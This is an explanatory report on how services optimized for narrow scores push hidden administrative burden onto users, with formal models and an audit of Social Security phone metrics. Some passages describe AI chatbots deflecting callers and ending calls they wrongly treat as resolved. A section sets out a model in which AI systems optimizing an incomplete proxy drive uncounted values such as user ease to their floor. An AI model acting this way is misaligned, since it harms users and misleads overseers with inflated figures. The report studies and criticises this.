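# How optimizing systems shift costs onto people as hidden administrative burden

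## What administrative burden is and what service figures leave out

Administrative burden is whatever a person finds onerous about dealing with an organisation, such as finding out what it offers, filling in forms, waiting, supplying proof and not knowing the outcome. Scholars of public administration developed the concept in the 2010s to study dealings between citizens and the state, but it applies nearly as well to a bank's call centre or an airline's chatbot. It is relevant to automation because many organisations run their services to improve a measured score, such as speed of answer or cost per case. If the score leaves out users' time and trouble, a change that gives them more work can look like an improvement.

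A retired woman in the United States might stop receiving her Social Security pension because her bank changed its routing number, the code that directs payments to it. She calls the national helpline of the Social Security Administration (SSA), where a phone bot gives her a general answer about direct deposit and ends the call. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), the agency counts callers as served whether an employee or an automated system dealt with them, so it counts her as served although her payment is still missing. She calls again, waits on hold, asks for a callback that never comes, finds her bank letters and identity papers, and finally travels to a local office.

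The fictional woman's troubles resemble those of real people. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a woman who lost her payments after her bank changed its routing number and had to borrow from her family. The agency had flagged her account for fraud, and she travelled 30 minutes to an office to prove her identity. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, who called repeatedly about new bank details and never got the callback she had requested. The agency's website did not recognise her middle initial and locked her out. The Anchorage office was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's staff eventually fixed the problem.

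### The three costs

*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) gives the standard account. It distinguishes a rule, which is the same for everyone, from the burden, which is what a particular person goes through to deal with that rule. It divides the burden into three kinds of cost.

Learning costs are the time and effort it takes to find out what a service offers, who qualifies and how to proceed. Surveys that Moynihan and colleagues cite found that 43% of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US tax credit for low earners, had never heard of it, and 33% wrongly thought they did not qualify.

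Compliance costs are the time, effort and money spent on forms, proof, waiting and repeated contact. The evidence is strongest for these costs. Among people not taking part in the US food stamp programme, 40% cited the paperwork and another 37% cited the difficulty of finding time to apply. In one study, helping people with the application raised the number of applications by almost 80% compared with only telling them they were eligible, which suggests that information alone does little for people who have trouble with the form.

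Psychological costs are the stress, stigma, loss of autonomy and uncertainty that the process causes. Researchers have found these harder to isolate. A field experiment with letters designed to reduce the stigma of the tax credit did not raise take-up, and Moynihan and colleagues concede that compliance and psychological costs are hard to separate in practice. For example, a shorter form may work partly because it is less humiliating.

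The article uses behavioural economics to explain why a few extra questions can matter so much. People put off effort even when the later gain is large, and they tend to stay in their current situation, so a step that looks trivial to its designer can stop many applicants. Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, which develops the same framework, argue that the least advantaged people face the most burdens and have the fewest resources for overcoming them.

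Both works also argue that burdens are often a deliberate political choice. Few voters or legislators track how long an application form is, so a government can change who gets a benefit without openly changing the law on who qualifies. Moynihan and colleagues call this "hidden politics". They studied Wisconsin's Medicaid program, which is public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Governors Thompson and Doyle shortened forms, opened new ways to apply and enrolled some people automatically. Governor Walker added a processing fee for renewals and lengthened the waiting period from six months to a year for people who had missed a premium.

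The case study draws on 24 interviews and many programme documents, and it infers that the changes were deliberate because they match each governor's politics. The match is imperfect, since Walker also introduced automatic renewal for some groups, and Thompson accepted several of his simplifications because the Clinton administration required them for federal approval. A study of one programme in one state can show that politicians use burdens as a tool, but not how common the practice is.

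The framework accepts that some burdens are justified. Herd and Moynihan agree that a programme for poor people has to check who is poor, and they ask how many eligible people it is worth losing to stop one case of fraud. Some economists go further and defend burdens as "ordeals" that are supposed to screen out people who do not really need the benefit (Moynihan, *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?*).

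### Sludge, and the same problem in companies

The administrative burden framework concerns the state, while the term "sludge" also covers companies. Sludge commonly means friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want or are entitled to. In *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), the economist Richard Thaler used the term for the harmful counterpart of a "nudge", a design that steers people towards good choices without forcing them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, his co-author on nudging, treated sludge more fully in *Sludge Audits* (2019). He imagines a phone company that advertises a $200 rebate, requires customers to claim it by post, and is pleased that many of them never will. In another example, a television network sells subscriptions in one click but lets customers cancel only by telephone, after a long wait and a series of questions.

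Thaler and Sunstein define sludge differently. Thaler told Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels* that sludge has two marks, "Friction and bad intentions." For Sunstein, the friction has to be excessive or unjustified, but an organisation may impose it "intentionally or inadvertently". An administrative burden may therefore be worth imposing, whereas sludge by his definition is not. Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, points out that Sunstein relaxes this in his later book, where he allows that some sludge helps people by slowing down a rash decision. Sunstein's position on intent is more useful for studying automated services, since the motive behind a phone menu is usually much harder to establish than the friction in it.

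### Scores, and the costs outside them

In this report, an optimizing system is an organisation, a piece of software, or both together, adjusted to improve a measured score. One example is a call centre whose managers review weekly figures and keep whatever changes raised them. Another is a chatbot that engineers retune until more conversations end without a transfer.

The score is usually an aggregate metric, a single figure that sums up performance over many cases, most often as an average or a percentage. Anyone running a service for millions of people needs such figures, but they don't show how the trouble is distributed. An average of ten minutes per caller could mean that everyone spends ten minutes, or that most spend two while those who are deaf, confused or calling about something unusual spend an hour or more.

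An offloaded cost is a cost of running a service that the user bears and the service's score leaves out. Time on hold falls on the caller, but it is not an offloaded cost if the service is scored on it, because the organisation then has a reason to reduce it.

A hypothetical example can help distinguish offloading from other burdens. An applicant spends 60 minutes travelling to an office, where a clerk takes 10 minutes to look up her citizenship in a register. The agency then stops looking people up and requires a certificate, which takes each applicant 40 minutes to obtain. Staff time falls to zero, and the applicant's time rises to 100 minutes. The agency has shifted the work to applicants, who need 40 minutes to do what took the clerk 10. If the agency had linked its computers to the register instead, staff time would also have fallen to zero, but the applicant would still have spent only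 60 minutes. A score based on staff time improves equally in both cases. The 60-minute journey is also a real burden that nobody counted, but it existed before the agency changed anything.

The burden that service figures leave out is probably very large. Brennan-Marquez and Maher (2025), in *Micro-Costs*, argue that the law has essentially ignored the small demands on attention that fill modern life. Webb, in *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*, written for the British government's AI Studio, cites an estimate that people in the UK spend 15 billion hours a year on administration in their personal lives. Neither source identifies who imposed the burden. Showing that a service shifted burden onto its users requires measuring their burden before and after the change.

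Real changes often mix the types. Höglund Rydén, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mitigating Administrative Burdens* that digital self-service has citizens carry out tasks that public professionals used to do. That moves work to citizens, though an online form may also save them a journey. Burdens can also be removed on a large scale. Herd and Moynihan report that US tax authorities already hold enough data to work out the tax of about 40% of taxpayers in advance, and cite an estimate that doing so would save 225 million hours. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) argues that AI agents acting for citizens could lower all three costs by reading long rules, completing the required steps and handling the contact with officials.

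### How a cost reaches the user

Costs move by a handful of routes, and a single case can involve several of them.

- The service ends a contact in an automated channel, so that it does not reach a member of staff. This is deflection. If the bot has solved the problem, both sides save time; if not, the person must start again. A caller named John McGing told KFF Health News that the SSA's bot met his question about preventing overpayments with canned answers until it malfunctioned and put him through to an employee. A legal aid lawyer told AARP that the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, but that it still disconnected some clients after wrongly treating their question as answered. Regulators have begun to respond: according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from January 2027 businesses in California must try to connect such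 customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back.

- Waiting goes on after the clock has stopped. The SSA, for instance, enters an accepted callback as a wait of zero. A callback is a genuine convenience, since the person can do something else in the meantime, but the problem stays unsolved until the phone rings.

- The organisation demands proof from the person. In 2025 the SSA began to require some people who changed their bank details to verify their identity in person if an automated check found an anomaly. It expected this to affect about 5.8 million people and to cost the government nearly $1.2 billion, mostly in staff time. Demands for proof can thus burden both sides at once, in the service of a different goal such as preventing fraud.

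- The service leaves errors for the person to find. One caller asked the SSA's bot about an appeal over a disability overpayment and heard about a railroad retirement programme. That mistake was at least obvious. A plausible wrong answer is worse, because the user has to check it against another source. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of language models that help people with benefits, treats this checking as a compliance cost in its own right. It weighs most on people who distrust the model, while those who trust it too much rarely check at all.

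- People give up and drop out of the figures. KION carried the story of a 66-year-old man who spent roughly six hours on the phone to Social Security over at least half a dozen calls, gave up, and went to queue at an office instead. The effect on an average is simple arithmetic. If three callers wait 10 minutes and two wait 60, the mean is 30 minutes. If the last two hang up and the service averages only answered calls, the mean is 10.

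Administrative burden can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a manager tries ten changes to a phone menu and keeps those that lower the cost per call. Some lower it because callers get their answer sooner, others because callers give up. The manager keeps both kinds, and software that adjusts itself to lower the same figure will do the same. Burden can also arise because an organisation is unable to run a service well. The Obama administration wanted people to sign up for health insurance, yet Herd and Moynihan count the disastrous launch of its federal insurance exchange among the causes of burden. Intent does affect how much blame an organisation deserves, but once managers know that a figure is improving because people are giving up, they can no longer plead ignorance, and keeping the arrangement is a deliberate choice.

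Each kind of evidence on administrative burden has its own gap. Formal models can show when an organisation benefits from shifting a burden onto users, but not how often organisations do it. Audits show what a published figure includes, but seldom cover what happens to callers after the call. Experiments can isolate the effect of one change, in one setting and on the outcomes recorded. Public inquiries and interviews reveal hours spent and distress that no database holds. They draw mostly on people for whom things went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how common the trouble is. Benchmarks for AI service agents allow thousands of repeatable trials, but the customer is often simulated by a language model, which is not harmed by a delay or a lost pension.

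## Formal models of why uncounted costs are moved to users

### Objectives that leave something out

Well-meaning managers can still harm a service's users if the service's target covers only part of what the managers care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show when such an omission does damage. The paper is about AI systems, but its model applies to any system that optimizes a proxy objective, a measurable goal given to the system in place of everything its designers or users care about.

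The model describes the world by L attributes, each a number measuring something the designer values. A utility function U combines these numbers into one measure of overall value and rises whenever any attribute rises. A function C, which also rises with every attribute, measures the resources a state of the world uses. Because resources are scarce, only states with C at or below zero are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer cannot write down all L attributes, so the proxy objective depends on only J of them, with J less than L. The system then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as high as possible.

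The running example is a website that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the system optimizes a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement, overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with any other pair.

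By Theorem 1, if such a system settles in a final state, every attribute outside the proxy is at its floor. Suppose a service has settled while users' ease, which the proxy omits, is still above its floor. Lowering ease slightly would free resources, because C rises with every attribute. The service could use those resources to improve something the proxy counts, such as speed. This new state would be possible and have a higher score, so the service had not reached its highest score. The argument holds whether or not the system is hostile to users, and whatever algorithm it uses, as long as ease takes up resources that speed could use.

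### A service with two attributes

A smaller example shows the path as well as the end point. Let a be the speed of a service and b its ease of use, where b cannot fall below 0 and a² + b² cannot exceed 100. The service's true value is a + b, but its score is a alone. It starts at a = 2 and b = 9, so a² + b² is 85, which is below the limit.

| Stage | Speed (the score) | User ease | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
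| Start | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Slack used up | 4.4 | 9 | 13.4 |
| Highest true value | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Highest score | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first improvement in speed doesn't reduce ease, because the service had slack. Once the slack is gone, every further gain in speed reduces ease. For a while the service's true value still increases, because speed rises by 2.7 and ease falls by only 1.9, but users are already worse off. On the last stretch speed rises by another 2.9 and ease falls by 7.1, which leaves the true value lower than it was at the start. The score rises steadily to five times its starting level, so a manager who sees only the score cannot tell these stages apart.

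This path assumes that the service becomes harder to use only when it can't get faster any other way. A system scored on speed alone gets no credit for keeping the service easy to use, so it might make the service harder to use even when it could get faster without doing so.

The result also depends on the constraint being curved. Because its terms are squared, each extra unit of speed takes away more ease than the last. If the constraint were a straight line, such as a + b ≤ 12, each unit of speed would take away exactly one unit of ease. Users would still lose all their ease, but the true value would stay at 12. The agency that began to require citizenship certificates made a much worse exchange, taking 40 minutes of each applicant's time to save 10 minutes of a clerk's.

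Theorem 2 states when a fall in overall value is certain. For any level of value, however low, pushing any incomplete proxy to its limit will end at or below that level, as long as an uncounted attribute has a low enough floor. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every level of value, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction has to lead somewhere impossible or bad. The straight-line example doesn't meet this condition because, with no floor on ease, speed could rise forever while ease fell by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds in a common type of case, where each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it takes.

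Any floor on ease higher than about 1.1 would leave the service in the example better off than at the start. If a rule kept ease at 5 or above, the service would end with a speed of 8.7 and a true value of 13.7, well above where it began. In practice, the floor depends partly on whether people can go elsewhere. A shop can treat a customer only so badly before she switches to another one. Someone whose only income is a state pension has no second agency to turn to, so her floor may be very low.

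Better technology relaxes the constraint. Suppose new software raises the limit from 100 to 144. Speed and ease can then both rise from 7.1 to 8.5, for a true value of 17. But a service still scored on speed alone will, if fully optimized, reach a speed of 12 and an ease of 0. Its true value of 12 is higher than in the original starting state but lower than the 14.1 that was possible with the old software. Automation can therefore make a service better for everyone, but it can also leave users with less than they had before if the service is scored too narrowly.

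None of these figures comes from a real service, and none follows from the theorems. To measure the loss in a particular service, a researcher would have to find out how much more time users spend for each minute of staff time saved, and how much of the slack the service has already used. People could also dispute the choice to add speed and ease with equal weights.

### Changing the objective over time

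One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to hold every uncounted attribute fixed while the system improves the counted ones. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then also a gain in true value. In the two-attribute example, the service would use up the slack, take nothing from users, and stop at a true value of 13.4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this remedy is hard to apply when the uncounted attributes are many and unknown.

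The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the system could greatly reduce ease for a tiny gain in speed before the first review. In that worst case, the best policy is to switch the system off immediately. The remedy therefore also requires the assumption that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces uncounted attributes only as much as it needs to raise the counted ones.

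Under that assumption, designers can choose a proxy that works for a while by including the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", the value each adds per unit of resources used. Close to the current state, an efficient improvement in such a proxy always raises true value. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/(2a) for speed and 1/(2b) for ease, so speed is the right target as long as a is smaller than b. The sensitivities are equal when speed and ease are both 7.1. If the service has already overshot to a speed of 9 and an ease of 4.4, its managers should target ease instead. In the model, regularly revising the proxy while freezing whatever it currently leaves out leads to the best possible state.

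Revising the proxy works only if reviews are frequent enough to keep up with the changes the system makes, and if the designers can see the whole state of the world at each review, including the attributes the proxy omits. An agency that records how quickly it answers calls but nothing about what callers went through cannot tell when to switch targets, however often it reviews them.

### Paying people for what is easy to measure

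Economists had studied a similar problem among human workers thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Linking pay to performance then makes people work harder and also directs their attention towards the measured tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would draw effort away from encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

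In another example, homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing repairs on time, even though delays are common and very disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often include one. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by what the customer can check. In their model, a builder divides his time between punctuality, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which nobody can. The job is worthless without some care, the builder finds both equally tiring, and he is willing to do a moderate amount of work for a flat fee. With a flat fee, he does not mind how he splits his hours, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for punctuality, he spends no time on care because it earns him nothing extra. The job is then worth nothing, so the homeowner does best to offer no bonus.

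Few real tasks compete so completely. When working on one task makes another easier, rewarding the measured one helps both, and the optimal bonus under the model's formula is larger. A call centre that improves its reference database, for example, may well give quicker and more accurate answers. Where speed and care compete, the theory favours weaker incentives for speed, closer checks on quality, or separate jobs. An organisation could judge one team strictly on the number of passwords it resets and pay another a flat salary to deal with disputed claims.

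The flat fee works because people take some care in a job without extra pay. Engineers who tune a chatbot on a single metric cannot count on it to take such care unless they have built that in. To weaken the incentive, they have to tune the chatbot less aggressively or add something to the metric.

### Hassle as a way to save money

In both of these models the person in charge wants users to do well, but a company may profit from the burden itself. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, model a complaints department with two levels. Staff at the first level can offer only limited compensation. A customer who wants more has to take the claim to a manager, which takes more time and adds to her irritation. This structure can increase the company's profit because customers with less serious claims do not take them further and some dishonest customers give up.

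*Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), a general account of the research, draws on interviews with call-centre managers and a study of more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel. It argues that some companies would find hassles for customers profitable even if removing them cost nothing. One call centre in India, which worked for a seller of language courses, did not allow its first-level staff to give refunds. The staff told customers who insisted to call the American headquarters during business hours.

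A simplified example with invented numbers shows how burden can save a company money. A hundred customers each have a valid claim to $50. The first level can offer a $10 voucher, and a manager will pay in full. Reaching the manager takes trouble, which customers value at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $80. The 50 customers who value it at less than the $40 they would gain go on to the manager, and the rest take the voucher. The company pays out $3,000 instead of $5,000. Customers lose the $2,000 that it saves, plus about $1,000 worth of trouble that benefits nobody. Burden produces the saving here, whereas in the speed-and-ease model it was a side effect of chasing a score. If the company removed the trouble, it would have to pay every customer in full.

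*Why is customer service so bad?* cites research suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs when they complain. If so, a tiered system pays them less on average for the same claim, even when no rule mentions them.

Tiers do stop some false claims. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), which presents an earlier version of the model, derives the tiered structure even when the company must honour legitimate complaints. Competition also limits the tactic, since annoyed customers can leave. RetailWire reports that Zhu thinks firms fighting for market share prioritize service, and that he suspects even Amazon would cut back if competition eased. Interviews at about a dozen companies show that the structure exists and that managers know its effect on payouts, but not how much of the waiting and transferring in customer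 service is meant to limit payouts and how much is ordinary understaffing.

### When the first tier is an AI agent

Hassle normally costs the company something too, because it has to pay the employee who refuses the refund, but a chatbot removes most of that cost. In the example of the hundred customers, if an employee argued with each customer for 20 extra minutes at a dollar a minute, the company would lose the whole $2,000 saving.

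Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, build this into a model of a "gatekeeper", a first point of contact that tries to solve a problem and passes on whatever it cannot solve. The company pays to train the bot, after which each conversation costs almost nothing. The company's best policy is therefore to have the bot try everything it is programmed to try before transferring anyone. A human gatekeeper would often transfer sooner, because other customers are waiting. The model's bot can make only "cold" transfers, in which the customer starts again with someone who knows nothing about the problem. In their survey, customers strongly disliked cold transfers and preferred a personal handover even when it meant a longer wait.

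In some cases, however, the model shows a chatbot improving service. In one example, the most profitable option without a bot is to employ three people who transfer a customer after one failed attempt, which yields a profit of 1.70 per period. Adding a bot that solves roughly three problems in ten raises the profit to 2.40 with the same staff and policy. Profit is highest, at 2.82, with a bot and two employees who never transfer anyone. The bot handles enough problems that the employees can keep working on each of the others until it is solved, and the better service attracts more customers. When wages are higher, though, the most profitable option is a single employee who always transfers a customer after one failed attempt.

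These favourable cases rest on assumptions about the customer. People in the model know in advance how well each channel performs and can go elsewhere, so the company loses revenue if it wastes their time. Everyone the service admits eventually gets an answer. These assumptions do not fit a pensioner calling the only agency that can restore her payments. The cold transfer, however, is based on interviews from November 2022, and a current AI agent could plausibly hand over a summary of the conversation.

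An AI agent could also make hassle less necessary. With access to purchase records, it might confirm a valid claim in seconds and pay it, leaving little need for a tedious procedure to catch false ones. But such a procedure would still save the company money when honest customers gave up, so whether the company used the agent this way would depend on its goals. The timing of human help also matters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which employees took over chats that the AI couldn't handle. They maintained service quality but took extra time, and they were much less effective once a customer had become frustrated.

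### The case for ordeals

Economists who defend some burdens as ordeals argue that these burdens can help the people who bear them. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, start from the fact that a government cannot see how much each applicant needs help. They define an ordeal as a pure burden that a person must bear to qualify. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. An ordeal that takes away 11 units leaves the first with a gain of 89 and deters the second.

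The ordeal wastes 11 units of well-being, but it frees a whole payment for someone else. Two payments produce 110 units without the ordeal and 178 with it, even after subtracting the burden it imposes, because the government can give both to people in great need. Tedious forms and queues may sort applicants in this way, which works even if the government has no information about them.

The argument is stronger when it includes the size of the benefit, because a small burden on the intended recipient can make a more generous programme possible. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe two people, one able to earn twice the other's hourly wage. The government wants to help the low earner, but it can observe only earnings, not ability. If it pays anyone below a certain income, the more able person may work less and collect the money. To prevent this, the government has to keep the payment small or the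 income limit low. In their numerical example, a limit that lets the low earner work as much as he likes allows a payment of 1.25. A stricter limit makes him work less than he would choose, but it deters the other person enough that the payment can rise to 1.575, which leaves the low earner better off overall. The same logic applies to the burden of a queue.

In their introduction to a set of articles on the ethics of ordeals, Eyal and Herlitz give waiting times, travel and form-filling in health care as modern examples. Zeckhauser points out in *Strategic Sorting* that where the state heavily subsidises treatment, the alternatives to an ordeal are quotas or prices. A price directly screens out poor people, while a wait at least requires only time, which everyone has.

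Whether an ordeal sorts applicants correctly depends on who finds it hardest. Nichols and Zeckhauser say that it must be substantially harder on impostors than on the people the programme is for, and that any real set of restrictions will deny help to some who should get it. Suppose the person who would gain 100 units is ill or reads the language badly, so that the form is a burden of 101 units to her. The person who would gain 10 is used to paperwork, and the burden on him is 5. Now he applies and she does not. The form screens out the person who would gain more, yet the number of applications is the same as in the first case, where it sorted people correctly.

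### Complexity and the people who never apply

Kleven and Kopczuk (2011), in *Transfer program complexity and the take-up of social benefits*, give the fullest formal treatment of this problem. In their model, complexity is a by-product of checking who qualifies. They distinguish three kinds of mistake: some eligible people never apply, some eligible applicants are refused, and some ineligible people receive the benefit. Requiring more interviews and documents makes decisions more accurate, but it also makes applying harder, so more eligible people stay away.

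In a 2008 working paper, Kleven and Kopczuk show mathematically how equally eligible people can fare differently. The agency cannot observe a person's true earning ability, a. It sees a plus a random error, and pays the benefit if the sum is below a cut-off, ā. The spread of the error is σ/α, where α is the rigor of the checks and σ varies from person to person. Language barriers and unfamiliarity with official procedures increase σ. The probability of receiving the benefit is P(α(ā − a)/σ), where P is the cumulative distribution of the error.

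As an example with invented numbers, suppose α and ā − a both equal 1 and the errors follow a normal distribution. An applicant with a σ of 1 has an 84% chance of success, and one with a σ of 2 has a 69% chance. If the benefit is worth 100 and applying takes effort equivalent to 75, the first can expect to gain 9 and applies. The second can expect to lose 6 and does not apply. She is just as poor and would spend the same effort on the form, so only her greater uncertainty keeps her from applying.

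Kleven and Kopczuk find that a government with a limited budget, trying to lift as many poor people as possible to a minimum income, will generally choose a complex programme and accept that some eligible people do not take part. Incomplete take-up can therefore result from a good policy. But the government in their model counts all three kinds of mistake: eligible people who do not apply, eligible people who are rejected, and ineligible people who are paid. A real agency may closely track payments to ineligible people but have no record of eligible people who never applied. If its performance measure counts fraud but omits non-applicants, that measure is an incomplete proxy of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, and the agency will keep adding complexity past the point at which the model's government would stop.

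Mistakes are common even when people do apply. Kleven and Kopczuk cite an estimate for US disability insurance that puts wrongful awards at about 20% and wrongful rejections at about 60%. The theory gives no general answer on whether complexity drives away the right people. More capable applicants may find forms easier, but their time is also worth more to them, and only experiments can establish which effect is stronger in a given programme.

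### Applicants with AI of their own

All of these screening models assume that filling in a form takes effort, and an AI assistant that does this for the applicant removes much of that effort. If AI reduces the burden of the earlier ordeal from 11 units to 1, the person who stood to gain only 10 now applies, so the sorting no longer works. The person who would have gained 100 but could not manage the form also applies. Easier applications let in both the people the ordeal kept out correctly and those it kept out by mistake, and the net effect depends on how many there were of each.

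Hiring gives an early indication of how this might go, although in hiring the effort of writing is supposed to reveal ability rather than need. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) used data from Freelancer.com, an online market for freelance work. Before language models arrived, employers would pay considerably more for workers who had tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they would not. In a simulation in which written applications carry no information, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

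Organisations may keep a test that has stopped working. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) shows in a model that an employer's best screening rule can place a substantial burden on applicants even when their answers no longer improve its choice. Evaluators may also start to mark people down for having had help. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In 2025 most applicants submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, despite a ban. Their prose was better, but the programme admitted them less often than comparable applicants who had written their own essays. An experiment showed that admissions officers could often recognise AI writing and gave it lower ratings. If benefit officials reacted the same way, they might penalise a disabled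 claimant for using AI to fill in a form she could not complete without it.

People also submit more applications when applying is easier. According to Route Fifty's *AI risks creating a ‘demand machine’ for governments, report warns* (2026), the think tank New America expects AI to reveal needs that friction had hidden, giving governments more work and often different work. Some of that demand is for work public services should do, such as repairing a pothole that a resident reports only because reporting has become easy. But she will also expect a faster repair, even though AI hasn't helped the repair crew.

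British public bodies have begun to complain of an "AI clog". ifeng's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, describes complaints that take minutes to generate and far longer to check. An association of local government lawyers said that most had grown to ten times their former length, and that the longest known one ran to about 200 pages. Some cite foreign court cases that do not apply in Britain, but staff still have to read on in case the complaint contains a genuine grievance. Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026) reports a senior Labour caseworker's estimate that AI has played some part in half of the emails her office receives. In these cases the burden shifts from users to the organisation, which has to spend more time on work that users now do faster.

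The size of the surge is uncertain. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) note record backlogs in tribunals and similar trends among ombudsmen, and treat AI's contribution as an open question. Caseloads can also rise because more people have something to complain about.

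How organisations respond will decide who bears the cost next. Some of the British bodies have set word limits or now accept complaints only on fixed templates, and Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* warns that measures to hold back demand can also make access less equal. A word limit is a mild example. Requiring people to appear in person would be a more effective barrier, because a chatbot cannot attend for them, but it would be hardest on people who are ill, disabled or far from an office, including those who had only just become able to manage the form with AI.

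## Audits of reported phone service at two US agencies

An audit can establish whether a particular score omits a cost, because auditors can obtain the records behind a published figure and check which calls went into it. In 2025 the inspectors general who oversee the SSA and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, did this for telephone service. Both agencies had reported much shorter waits.

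### How a callback becomes a wait of zero

The Social Security Administration's (SSA) main telephone figure is the average speed of answer, which it defines as the average time callers actively wait on hold before they speak to an employee. On its *Social Security performance* web page, the agency set a goal of answering calls within an average of 18 minutes by the end of fiscal 2025, in September 2025, while also answering a larger share of calls.

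When the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the phone system tells the caller the estimate and offers to call her back while keeping her place in the queue. If she accepts the first offer, her wait goes into the average as zero. If she declines, holds for 20 minutes and accepts a later offer, her wait goes in as 20 minutes. The average excludes the time between hanging up and the callback in both cases.

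The SSA Office of the Inspector General counted 93.5 million calls to the national number in fiscal 2025.

| What happened to the call | Calls | Effect on the average speed of answer |
|---|---|---|
| An employee answered after the caller held | 9.3 million | The whole wait counts |
| An employee called back | 23.8 million | Zero, plus any time on hold before accepting |
| The automated system handled it | 34.7 million | None |
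| The call ended without service | About 25 million | None |

Only the first group, about one call in ten, had its whole wait counted in the average speed of answer, which was 15 minutes for the year. People who received a callback waited an average of 108.6 minutes for it.

### Rebuilding the average

A rough calculation shows how these waits could produce such a low figure. The auditors list monthly hold times, including 51 minutes in October 2024, 100 minutes in January 2025 and 19 minutes in September. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* reports a yearly average of 59 minutes. If 9.3 million people waited 59 minutes and 23.8 million waited zero, the average is about 17 minutes.

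The 59-minute hold time is probably a little high, because Nextgov's averages seem to give each month equal weight, however many people called. Nextgov also reports an average speed of answer of 15.9 minutes, which is close to the simple mean of the auditors' twelve monthly figures (16 minutes), while the auditors' own average is 15. Working backwards from the auditors' 15 minutes gives a hold time of about 53 minutes, which would lower every result in the next table by only a minute or two.

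SSA told the CNN reporter Tami Luhby that people who held in July 2025 waited 22 minutes on average and that callbacks made up 74% of the calls its employees handled. Counting callbacks as zero-minute waits gives an overall average of 5.7 minutes, but the agency published 7.5, Luhby reports in *Social Security says agents answer the toll-free phone line in 8 minutes*. People who held for a while before accepting a callback could account for the difference.

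The result changes greatly if time spent waiting for a callback counts for something.

| Value of a minute awaiting a callback, compared with a minute on hold | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 minutes |
| A quarter | 36 minutes |
| Half | 56 minutes |
| The same | 95 minutes |

The fair weight for time spent awaiting a callback depends on what the average is for. If the agency wants to know how long people went without help, a minute awaiting a callback should count as much as a minute on hold, and 95 is the right answer. If it wants to know how much of their day the queue took up, the weight should be lower, because people can cook dinner or work while they await a callback. Most people who reach an employee have accepted a callback, which supports a lower weight. But the agency doesn't tell callers how long the callback will take, and those who believe they are keeping their place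 in the queue will expect to wait about as long either way, so their choice shows only that they would rather wait off the phone.

A weight of zero for time spent waiting for a callback is hard to defend, though. The person has to keep her phone within reach and stay somewhere she can discuss her bank details, without knowing how long she will wait. The system tries to reach her three times. If employees have not reached her by the end of the day, it cancels the request, and she has to call again on another day. A teacher in a classroom or a warehouse worker on a shift may not be able to use that time freely at all. Researchers can measure how much a minute of each kind of waiting is worth, and the answer will differ between people.

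Counting even a small fraction of the time callers wait for a callback can change whether the agency met its target. Over the full year, the average stays under 18 minutes only if a minute awaiting a callback counts as less than about 4% of a minute on hold. By September, waits were much shorter, and the agency would have met the target at any weight up to about 25%, assuming callbacks made up the same share of calls as over the full year.

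### Callers outside the average

About 25 million calls ended without service, and the published wait times exclude them. SSA classes 21.3 million of these calls as abandoned in the queue. Callers in this group waited an average of 22 to 38 minutes, depending on the month, before giving up. If those averages apply to the whole group, they spent roughly 8 to 13 million hours waiting, compared with about 9 million hours for everyone who held and got through. The true figure could be quite different, because the group also includes people who missed three callback attempts and people whose callback SSA cancelled at the end of the day. The audit does not count these cases separately, so readers cannot tell how often SSA failed to make a promised callback.

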